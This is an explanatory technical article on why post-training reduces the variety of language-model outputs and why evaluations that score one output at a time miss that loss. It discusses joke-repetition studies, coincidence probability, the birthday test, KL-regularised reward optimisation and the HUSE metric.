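# Why diversity loss from post-training is hard to detect: judging single outputs and judging many together

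## What post-training changes, and two ways to evaluate a generator

Post-training is the part of a language model's training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It improves the typical answer, often by a wide margin, but it also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Researchers call a large loss of variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse". A reader can see the improvement in a single answer but has to compare several answers to see the loss of variety.

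An early study of ChatGPT shows the difference between judging single outputs and judging many together. In January 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked the chatbot for a joke a thousand times. They rotated through ten wordings of the request and opened a new chat each time so that earlier jokes couldn't influence later ones. One wording sometimes produced several jokes at once, which brought the total to 1,008. Most would pass as a chatbot's joke, such as the one about the scarecrow who won an award because he was outstanding in his field. When the researchers removed exact duplicates, 348 texts remained. When they also ignored opening phrases and stray line breaks, 128 remained. After they merged different wordings of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for about nine-tenths of everything ChatGPT had produced.

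The paper says the 25 jokes account for 917 of the 1,008 in one place and 909 in another, while the counts in its appendix add up to 920. All three figures are between 90 and 92 per cent of the total, so the main finding holds. The four most common jokes account for 502, just under half, though the paper says "more than 50%". The same counts imply that two jokes picked at random from the collection would match about one time in thirteen, so a user who asked twice would usually have heard two different jokes.

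The study shows that ChatGPT's repertoire of jokes was narrow, but not why. ChatGPT then ran on a version of GPT-3.5, and Jentzsch and Kersting had no access to the model's inner workings or training data. They suspected that post-training had fixed the favourite jokes in place, but they had no earlier version of the model to compare it with. They also acknowledged that people mostly retell jokes too. The model is now several generations old, but the pattern has persisted. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten language models with stories people had posted to an online writing forum, and found that the models' stories were consistently more similar to one another.

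### One output is one draw

A generator is a model that produces text or images by sampling from a probability distribution over possible outputs. A language model does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

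Q(x) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × … × Q(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The software produces a text by drawing one token at a time, appending each before drawing the next. A second run with the same prompt can draw a different token at any step. The scarecrow joke is the result of one run, so we can tell from it that the joke's probability is above zero, but not whether it is one in seven, as the counts from 2023 suggest, or one in a million.

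Users and developers can change the distribution without retraining the model by adjusting a setting called temperature. The software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At t = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token is chosen more often. At t = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which is a more even distribution. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and as t approaches zero the software picks the most likely token every time.

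Raising the temperature to get more varied text makes unacceptable tokens more likely, along with good ones that the model had neglected. Verine and colleagues explain that grammar and sense rule out nearly the whole vocabulary at most points in a text, but the model still gives every token some probability. In the simplified case that they analyse, the model's coverage of acceptable texts typically rises to a peak as the temperature increases, then falls below its level at t = 1. Some sampling methods adjust the temperature as the text proceeds, but *Control the Temperature* (2025) reports that even the best of these lose quality as the temperature rises. D K and Hatzel found that changing the temperature did little to make their stories less alike. Temperature still affects how varied a sample looks, so a comparison of two models has to state the temperature for each.

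### From base model to assistant

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published every step of their training, which few developers do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models in detail.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token in general text but has not yet been post-trained. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, scientific papers and other sources, then 100 billion tokens that favoured mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage with long documents. People continue the same opening in many ways, so a model that predicts their text well has to spread its probability over many continuations. Such a model may still make a poor assistant. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under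 Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note that its output can be statistically plausible and still miss what the user wanted. The distinction between base model and assistant has also become less clear. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the second stage, so their base model has already seen some of the material used to train assistants.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers assemble prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce each response given its prompt. At each position, training rewards only the token in the example, even when other tokens would also be good. Pretraining uses the same rule, but its trillions of tokens include many different continuations of similar openings, whereas a fine-tuning set may have only one response per prompt. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the resulting loss of variety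 to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting part of what it learned in pretraining. The examples may also come from few sources. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that two other language models wrote the roughly 2.3 million examples for Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

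Preference tuning comes next. It trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, choose over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, people compare outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model then replaces the human judge, scoring one output at a time, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The Olmo 3 team used DPO, with about 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct, the variant that answers directly. A GPT model chose the preferred response in some of the Instruct pairs.

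The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is right or code runs. The model attempts a problem, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Olmo 3's version also covers general chat, where no such check exists. The Olmo 3 team also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the two earlier stages, which lets researchers separate the effects of the stages.

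*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, describes the same three-stage sequence. Other developers' recipes differ in detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it responds. Post-training also takes less time than the base stages, about nine days compared with about 47 for the larger Olmo 3 model.

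### Four things called diversity

Researchers use "diversity" to mean several things. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes variety within a response from variety across responses, and variety within one model from variety between models. Karouzos and colleagues add a distinction from earlier work on RLHF, between repeated answers to one prompt and answers to different prompts. Together, these distinctions give four senses of diversity, which jokes can illustrate.

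| Sense | What an evaluator compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity within one answer | The parts of a single output | Twenty jokes in one reply |
| Per-prompt diversity | Repeated answers to the same prompt | One joke from each of many new chats, all with the same request |
| Across-prompt diversity | Answers to different prompts | A joke about cats and a joke about physics students |
| Diversity between models | Answers from different generators | Jokes from two companies' chatbots |

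Jentzsch and Kersting measured something close to per-prompt diversity, although using ten wordings of the prompt slightly mixed in across-prompt diversity. They also came across a lack of across-prompt diversity when they asked for a joke about machine learning and got the joke about the chicken crossing the road, with an algorithm in place of the chicken.

Diversity within a single answer can rise while per-prompt diversity, the variation between answers to the same prompt, falls. Suppose many people ask a model to suggest a seaside town for a weekend. Before post-training, each answer names either Whitby, Brighton or St Ives. After post-training, every answer recommends all three, with a sentence on each. Each answer now contains three towns instead of one, but per-prompt diversity has dropped to nothing. Anyone who reads only one answer from each model will find the new model more varied.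 Dhingra reports that current models tend to gather several perspectives into each answer, at the expense of variation between answers.

Variety between models can also change independently of the other kinds of variety. Suppose one chatbot always recommends Whitby and another always recommends Brighton. Neither has any per-prompt diversity, but their answers differ completely. If both later learn to choose evenly between the two towns, each becomes more varied and the difference between them disappears.

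Each of the four senses of diversity can apply to wording or to meaning, and the two can change in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-trained Olmo 3 models could use more varied language than their base model while the content of their answers became more similar. A claim that diversity rose or fell therefore means little unless it specifies which answers the evaluator compared and whether the comparison was of wording or meaning.

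### Judging outputs apart or together

Single-sample evaluation scores each output on its own and averages the scores. If s(x) is the score of output x, the result for n outputs is

(1/n) × [s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)]

Corpus-level evaluation examines many of a generator's outputs together, for example by comparing them in pairs. If d(x, y) measures how much two outputs differ, one corpus-level measure is the average of d over all pairs. Jentzsch and Kersting's sorting of the 1,008 jokes was a corpus-level evaluation, because they had to compare the jokes with one another to find the repeats. If they had asked volunteers to rate how funny each joke was, that would have been a single-sample evaluation of the same data.

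An evaluation that scores outputs one by one is single-sample even if it covers ten thousand of them, while comparing just two outputs for similarity is already a very small corpus-level evaluation. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 and members of the public complete humorous prompts, such as one about a lesser-known room in the White House. Two hundred people then rated 54 answers each without knowing their source, giving 10,800 ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.63 and the human ones 2.20. This does not contradict the 2023 study, because the task called for new jokes and the model supplied twenty per prompt on request. Each rating applies to a single joke, so the average would be the same whether or not the next twenty jokes repeated the first twenty. Gorenz and Schwarz also compared how widely the ratings varied, but that shows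 how far people agreed about funniness, not whether two jokes share a punch line.

Comparing answers from two models has the same limitation as scoring each answer separately when the goal is to detect sameness in one model's outputs. Google DeepMind reports results for Gemma 4 from Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from competing models without knowing which model wrote which. The two answers come from different models, and the vote records which is better, so nobody has to compare two of Gemma's answers with each other.

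Post-training can therefore raise the average score of a model's outputs while making them more alike, and the average alone does not show the change. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question. Answering it requires finding out how much variety post-training removes and in which of the four senses, how much of the lost variety consisted of bad answers, and whether people or programs that judge outputs one at a time could have noticed the loss of the rest.

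## What scores of single outputs can and cannot reveal

The average in a single-sample evaluation estimates a quantity with a simple form. Let p(y) be the probability that a generator produces output y, and let s(y) be the score that a judge gives it. As the number of scored outputs grows, their average approaches

Σ p(y) × s(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Each output adds its own score, weighted by its own probability. No term contains two outputs, so the sum is the same whether the outputs resemble one another or not.

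A quantity of this form is linear in p. If a developer combines two generators by tossing a fair coin to decide which one handles each request, the combined average is exactly halfway between the two original averages, whether the generators share all their outputs or none.

Suppose joke generator A draws evenly from 100 different jokes, and generator B draws evenly from only three of them. If judges rate every one of the 100 jokes 8 out of 10, both generators average 8. Yet two draws from A give the same joke 1 per cent of the time, while two draws from B do so 33 per cent of the time. More ratings would not reveal this difference, because every joke from either generator would still be rated 8.

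A third generator, which always tells the same joke that judges rate 9, has a higher average score than both A and B. A generator can reach the maximum possible average by always giving the top-rated output. Anyone who chooses between generators on average score alone therefore has no reason to prefer variety, and often has a reason to prefer less of it. According to *NoveltyBench* (2025), most benchmarks assess only the quality of a model's most likely answer, which leaves out the rest of the distribution.

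The argument assumes that an output's score doesn't depend on what else the generator produces. A judge who remembers the last fifty jokes and marks down repeats would break that assumption, but would also be comparing outputs, which is corpus-level evaluation.

### Two scores at once, and votes between models

Researchers who build diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time, often report two scores to try to catch problems that one would miss. Generative perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, so lower is better. Within-text entropy measures how varied the tokens are inside each text, which should expose a generator that repeats itself.

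A score computed on one text at a time exposes only repetition within that text. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 512 passages of real web text, with a perplexity of 15.14 and an entropy of 5.443. They then picked one fluent passage with a varied vocabulary and copied it 512 times. Perplexity fell to 6.43 and entropy rose to 5.735, so the copies scored better than the real texts on both. In another test, they made 512 versions of one article by changing its names and numbers. No two were identical, so a search for exact duplicates would have found nothing, but the versions had the same token at 986 of their 1,024 positions.

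Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) prove in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* that this weakness applies to any pair of single-output scores. Each possible output can be plotted as a point, with one score on each axis. A generator's pair of average scores is a weighted mean of these points, so it lies within the shape a rubber band would make around them. The best available trade-offs lie on the edge of that shape, and each stretch of edge joins two points. A generator with at most two different outputs can therefore match any optimal trade-off. Adding more scores helps very little, because matching an optimal trade-off takes at most three different outputs for three scores and ten for ten.

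Within-text entropy can also lead a developer to reject the more varied of two generators, because it can fall while variety across texts rises. When Amin and colleagues made an existing diffusion model favour its more likely tokens, the entropy of its texts fell from 5.79 to 5.35 at one setting. They also used a language model to sort the outputs by content in groups of eight. The effective number of kinds of content among the usable texts in a group rose from 4.73 to 5.74. Results from four other judge models mostly showed an increase in variety too.

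Votes between two models' answers, such as those on Arena, also reduce to an average of single-output scores. Suppose people compare answers from model M with answers from a rival R, and let w(y, z) be the chance that a voter prefers answer y to answer z. M's expected share of the votes is

Σ Σ p_M(y) × p_R(z) × w(y, z)

summed over all pairs of answers. For a given rival, we can add up the z terms first, which gives each answer y a fixed score: the share of votes it would win against R. M's vote share is then the average of that score over M's answers, and everything that holds for ratings holds for it too. If voters judge only how funny a joke is, A and B split the vote evenly. An LLM judge in place of the voters changes nothing, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) concludes that judges of this kind cannot penalise mode collapse, because they assess samples in isolation.

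### The chance that two outputs match

The joke example already contains a number that does separate A from B, which is the probability that two independent draws coincide. Both draws produce y with probability p(y) × p(y), so the total is

C = Σ p(y)²

The probability C that two independent outputs are the same joke is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 for A, which has 100 equally likely jokes, and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for B, which has three. No average of fixed single-output scores can reproduce C. Suppose two generators each always tell one joke, and their jokes differ. Both have C = 1. A generator that picks between them by coin toss has C = 1/2, but an average score that is 1 for both generators would also be 1 for the mixture.

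An evaluator can estimate C without knowing the probabilities by drawing a sample, counting the pairs of outputs that match and dividing by the total number of pairs. Suppose a sample of ten jokes contains one joke four times, another twice and four others once each. The first joke makes six matching pairs and the second makes one, so seven of the 45 pairs match and the estimate is 0.16. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026), a paper on drafting blocks of text, uses this estimator and shows that it is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. Adding up the squares of the observed shares would instead give 0.24, which is too high because it also counts each of the ten jokes as a match with itself.

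The inverse, 1/C, is an effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally likely, wholly different outputs that would match just as often. It is 100 for A and 3 for B. It is about 13 for the ChatGPT jokes of 2023, where two picked at random matched about one time in thirteen, even though the researchers counted 128 different texts after cleaning. The effective number is much lower than the count because 1/C gives little weight to rare outputs. For example, a generator that produces one joke half the time and splits the other half evenly among fifty others has 51 jokes but an effective number of just under four.

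Both C and 1/C depend on what the evaluator counts as a match. Two differently worded versions of the scarecrow joke match if the evaluator compares jokes, but not if it compares exact text. The Vendi Score allows for partial similarity, so the evaluator doesn't have to label each pair as a match or not. An evaluator can also compare only the good outputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) does this for problems with several valid solutions, using a pairwise measure that is zero when all of a model's correct answers use the same kind of solution. Neither accuracy nor model size reliably predicted that measure.

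### The birthday test

C is hard to estimate directly when it is tiny. If a generator has a million equally likely outputs, a sample of a hundred will almost certainly contain no repeats, so the estimate of C will be zero and its inverse infinite. The sample size at which repeats begin to appear still gives information about C, as in the birthday problem, where a group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday.

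With N equally likely outputs, the chance that m draws are all different is

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (m − 1)/N)

which is close to exp(−m²/2N) when m is much smaller than N. Repeats appear early because m draws form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a chance for a match. The probability of a repeat reaches one half at about 1.2 times the square root of N. For generator A, with its 100 jokes, ten draws contain a repeat 37 per cent of the time and thirteen draws 56 per cent. For B, three draws contain one 78 per cent of the time and four draws always do.

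Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this into a test for image generators. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator learns from a second network that distinguishes generated images from real ones. Training of this kind can produce realistic images while the generator covers only a small part of what it should. The test has four steps:

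1. Draw a sample of s images from the generator.
2. Use a program to find the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples to see how often duplicates appear.

If samples of size s often contain a duplicate, the generator can probably produce at most about s² different images. The second step uses a program because 400 images form 79,800 pairs, too many to compare comfortably by hand. A person has to make the final decision because two images of plainly the same face rarely match pixel for pixel.

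Arora and Zhang trained several GANs on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For two of them, samples of about 400 faces contained duplicates at least half the time, which suggests fewer than 160,000 different faces. For a third, duplicates were that common in samples of about 1,000, which suggests about a million different faces. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, they tested the generator with the most realistic images. A duplicate was likely among 500 of its aeroplanes but among only 50 of its cars or frogs, so it had perhaps 2,500 different cars. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the generator was producing new images repeatedly, not copying the training set.

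These figures are rough upper limits, because a better similarity program could only find more duplicates, which would lower the estimates. Image quality also matters, since people could not tell whether two faces were the same when the images were blurry. In generated bedrooms, the most similar pairs were faulty images that shared a noise pattern. This pattern appeared in 43 of 900 sampled images.

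When probabilities are uneven, the test can greatly underestimate how many different outputs a generator can produce. Arora and Zhang imagine a generator that produces one image 10 per cent of the time and otherwise draws evenly from a vast number of others. Twenty draws contain the favourite image at least twice about 61 per cent of the time, so the s² rule gives an estimate of around 400 different images, when there may be billions. They reply that such a strong favourite is itself a failure. Since C is about 0.1², or 0.01, the effective number is about 100, and the generator repeats itself as often as joke generator A does. The test therefore measures how often outputs repeat, and its result is safer to read as an estimate of the effective number than as a count of everything the generator can produce.

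The same reasoning can be reversed when the number of possible outputs is known. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) describes such a test for software that is supposed to pick evenly among the solutions to a logical formula. Too many or too few repeats are evidence that the software does not pick evenly. The paper adds that specialists in random number generators do not consider this the most reliable test available.

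Someone who compares a language model's outputs may still miss a large loss of diversity, because the number of answers they must read to have an even chance of seeing a repeat grows roughly with the square root of the model's effective number of answers. Suppose post-training cuts that effective number from a million to a thousand for some prompt. Someone who reads ten answers from the new model has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a repeat, and would need to read 38 for an even chance.

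### When the model's own probabilities are available

An evaluator can detect a loss of variety from single outputs if they can look up the probability that the model gave to each one. One joke from each generator is then enough to show the difference, because a joke from A has a probability of 1/100 and a joke from B has a probability of 1/3.

The general measure is entropy, the average of −log p(y):

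H(p) = −Σ p(y) × log p(y)

Entropy is the average negative logarithm of an output's probability, so an evaluator can estimate it from one draw per prompt over many prompts. With natural logarithms, each of A's jokes contributes 4.61 and each of B's contributes 1.10. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives another effective number, which is again 100 for A and 3 for B. A language model already computes the token probabilities needed for this estimate when it generates text.

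The linearity argument does not rule this out because −log p(y) is not a fixed score. Its value for the same joke depends on the generator, so H is not linear in p. Generative perplexity has a similar formula, but it takes the probabilities from a separate model that stays the same for every generator, so it is an ordinary single-output score. The within-text entropy that Jiang and colleagues criticise describes token frequencies in one text rather than the distribution over texts.

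Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that a judge without these probabilities cannot tell a model that covers every suitable sentence from one that always returns the same suitable sentence. Their measure, HUSE, therefore combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities.

Measuring entropy does not fully solve the problem, because the necessary probabilities can be hard to obtain. Companies that offer a model only as an online service may withhold its probabilities or reveal them for just a few candidate tokens. When a model writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, even its developer cannot directly read the probability of the answer alone, because many different chains of reasoning can lead to it. The probabilities must also reflect the temperature and other sampling settings that users get.

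The larger difficulty is that entropy counts different wordings as different outputs. Suppose a model always recommends Whitby for a weekend by the sea, in any of 1,000 equally likely phrasings. Its entropy equals that of a model that always uses the same phrasing but names any of 1,000 equally likely towns. The entropy of a text is the entropy of the idea plus the average entropy of the wording given the idea, and the total does not show how much comes from each. The Olmo 3 results on wording and content showed that this distinction matters in practice. To separate idea from wording, an evaluator has to compare texts and decide which ones express the same idea.

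Entropy and coincidence probability can also give very different results for an uneven generator. Suppose the generator that produces a favourite image 10 per cent of the time otherwise draws evenly from a million others. Its effective number of images is about 100 by coincidence probability and about 350,000 by entropy. Coincidence probability reflects how often a user will see repeats, while entropy gives more weight to the many rare images.

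### The training reward is also a single-output score

Reinforcement learning optimises the same kind of average that a single-sample evaluation measures. If r(y) is the reward for output y and p(y) is the probability that the model produces it, training raises the average reward Σ p(y) × r(y). If the objective has no other term, the model maximises it, as before, by always producing the output with the highest reward.

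Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, multiplied by a coefficient β. The full objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) × r(y) − β × Σ p(y) × log[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

Its best solution takes only a few lines to derive. Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

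J(p) = −β × Σ p(y) × log[p(y) / (p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it to obtain a distribution p*. Then

J(p) = β × log Z − β × Σ p(y) × log[p(y) / p*(y)]

The term with Z does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when p equals p*, so the optimum is

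p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

DPO starts from the same formula.

For any two outputs a and b, Z cancels and the odds between them are

p*(a) / p*(b) = [p_ref(a) / p_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

When β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. When β is 1, the same gap multiplies them by only about 1.6. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change.

Suppose the reference model is joke generator A, and one of its 100 jokes has a reward 0.5 higher than the rest. The gap might reflect only raters' preference for familiar phrasing, known as typicality bias. With β at 0.1, the favoured joke rises from 1 per cent of the output to 60 per cent, and the effective number of jokes falls from 100 to 2.8. The average reward rises, and the other 99 jokes are as good as before.

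The same formula also describes a harmless loss of variety. Suppose the reference model has 100 good jokes and 100 failed ones, all equally likely, and each failed joke scores 0.5 lower. Training makes the failed jokes very rare. The effective number falls from 200 to about 101, but the good jokes remain equally likely relative to one another. A fall in the effective number therefore does not by itself show whether a model has lost anything of value.

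*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that with common settings the optimal distribution p* often has a single peak, so a model that loses its variety may be doing exactly what its objective specifies. A small difference in reward can produce such a peak. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by more than 10⁴³. A single peak can also occur when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they usually do in mathematics. If the reference model strongly favours one correct answer over the others, the optimum favours it just as strongly whatever the value of β, although rare correct answers do become more likely relative to wrong ones.

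To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary KL penalty, every run but one ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model had favoured.

The result goes further than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so a run that ended with only 2s cannot have reached it. Something in training must also have contributed. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. In their simplified model without a KL penalty, the push on each output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40 per cent of the time, another 20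 per cent, and wrong answers the rest. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers exceed it by 0.4, but the pushes are 0.16 and 0.08. The more common answer's lead therefore grows, even though the two are equally good.

A KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in saying that this collapse is inevitable regardless of regularisation. However, the penalty can be weak, and real training stops long before it reaches any optimum.

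*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It observes that p* gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and infers that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The observation is correct, but it only establishes which outputs remain possible, not how often they appear. In the example with the favoured joke, all 100 jokes remain possible, but the effective number is still 2.8. An output whose odds have fallen by a factor of 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

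The KL penalty can preserve variety if developers adjust the rewards to account for it. GX-Chen and colleagues use the odds formula to calculate how much extra reward a good but rare output needs to become as likely as a good and common one. When they added that amount in the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The adjusted reward still scores one output at a time. It works because the KL penalty, unlike the expected reward, is not linear in p.

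They also trained a small chat model on real users' requests, which is closer to ordinary post-training. With one standard method, the average reward rose from 10.94 to 15.56. A measure of variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.514, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192. The number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.88, well within the margin of error. The loss was modest, and the reward, which developers normally watch during training, did not reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that an LLM judge can reveal part of such a loss when asked to assess diversity, but that most standard RLHF training loops include no such check.

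## Experiments with judges who see one output at a time

In 2019, Hashimoto and colleagues measured how much human judges miss when they read a generator's sentences one by one. They first reviewed 26 papers on text generation from a large 2018 conference. Twenty used human judges, and six of those used no measure of diversity. When researchers reported both human ratings and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human text, the two almost always applied to different outputs. People rated text produced by searching for the likeliest wording, while perplexity was calculated from the model's full distribution. Readers could conclude that a system was both good and varied, when it was one or the other depending on how someone ran it.

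### A guessing game between people and models

Hashimoto and colleagues treated evaluation as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether a sentence comes from a person or from the model, and a discriminator has to say which. They define an ideal score as

L* = 2 × (lowest error rate that any discriminator could reach)

If the model produces the same sentences as people with the same probabilities, nobody can do better than chance, so the error rate is one half and L* is 1. If people and the model never produce the same sentence, L* is 0.

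The joke generators show why this score penalises a lack of variety. Suppose people tell generator A's 100 jokes equally often, and the model is generator B, which produces only three of them. A discriminator with access to both distributions labels those three jokes "model" and the rest "person". It is wrong only for the 3 per cent of people's jokes that are among the three, so its overall error rate is 1.5 per cent and L* is 0.03, almost as bad as the score of a model that produces gibberish.

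A human judge in the same game doesn't know the model's probabilities and can only guess, because a person might have told any of B's jokes. The judge is wrong half the time, as they would be with a model that told all 100 jokes. Hashimoto and colleagues considered showing judges several of a model's outputs at once to give them some idea of its range, but decided that this would be expensive and unnecessary.

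Their alternative follows from Bayes' rule. If h(y) is the probability that a person produces sentence y and p(y) is the probability that the model does, the chance that y came from a person is

h(y) / [h(y) + p(y)]

The best guess is "person" whenever h(y) is larger than p(y), so the ideal discriminator needs only these two numbers for each sentence. The model supplies p(y). To estimate h(y), Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers how typical each sentence was and averaged their ratings. They checked these averages on Reddit comments, where they could count how often people had written each sentence. The average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of that count.

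HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation, applies the idea to 100 human and 100 model sentences for each task. Each sentence becomes a point with two coordinates: its average rating, and the model's log-probability for it divided by its length. A classifier guesses the source of each point from the 16 points nearest to it, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, which reflects only what human judges can detect. The diversity part is

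HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

A HUSE-D of 1 means adding the model's probabilities to the ratings did not help the classifier. A low value means the classifier could use the probabilities to detect a difference from human writing that it could not detect from the ratings alone. Hashimoto and colleagues tried several ways of producing text on each task, including one that retrieved a story ending from the training data.

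| Task and method | Human-judged part (HUSE-Q) | Diversity part (HUSE-D) |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings, retrieved | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Anyone who relied on the ratings would have chosen the lower temperature. With ratings alone, the classifier misclassified 29 per cent of the headlines at a temperature of 1.0 and 46 per cent at 0.7. The second figure is close to chance, so by that measure the headlines at 0.7 were nearly as good as human ones. When the classifier also had the model's probabilities, its error rate at 0.7 fell to 13 per cent, and the model was easier to tell apart from people overall than it had been at 1.0.

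One of the news stories reported that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had fired their president and general manager. A journalist's headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and the model's more literal one received the same average rating, 4.3. But at the lower temperature the model had almost no chance of producing the journalist's headline, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two jobs. Raters could not tell this from the headlines.

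The crowdworkers rated how typical a sentence was, not how good or interesting it was. A lower temperature favours likely wording, so one would expect the headlines to seem more typical. The gain in ratings might have been smaller if the crowdworkers had been asked a different question.

Post-training changes the model's distribution itself, so sampling directly from an assistant doesn't protect against a narrow range of answers. Hashimoto and colleagues considered human evaluation appropriate for systems that sample directly from the model, because sampling at a temperature of 1.0 gave a HUSE-D above 0.9 on every task. That was reasonable in 2019, when their models had only learned to predict human text, but it no longer holds for assistants.

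### A preference for familiar text

Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, but typicality bias may still lead raters to favor the more typical one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of this bias on psychological research in which people came to like things they had met before, and judged text that was easy to process as truer and better.

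To look for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model. They then estimated how far a difference in typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating, using the following model of the reward:

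r(y) = u(y) + α × log p_ref(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, p_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. This means an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59 per cent of the time instead of 50. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

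Across four other preference datasets and five smaller base models, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54 to 62 per cent of the time.

It is less clear how much of this comes from a liking for the familiar. Correctness is only one part of what makes an answer good. A clear, grammatical answer that keeps to the question is probably both more helpful and more predictable to a base model, so α may partly reflect a preference for better answers. Most of the four additional datasets lack separate correctness ratings, so their results can't be adjusted even for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of them. The evidence shows that raters tend to choose predictable answers. To the extent that those answers really are better, training on the raters' choices removes worse answers along with unfamiliar ones.

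The effect on the trained model follows from the optimum under a KL penalty. Substituting the reward above into that formula gives

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For equally useful answers, the last factor is the same, so their relative probabilities depend only on p_ref(y)^γ. Since γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, answers that were already common become more common. The effect is like lowering the temperature to 1/γ for whole answers instead of single tokens. It occurs because typicality bias gives equally good answers different rewards. If their rewards were equal, their relative probabilities would not change.

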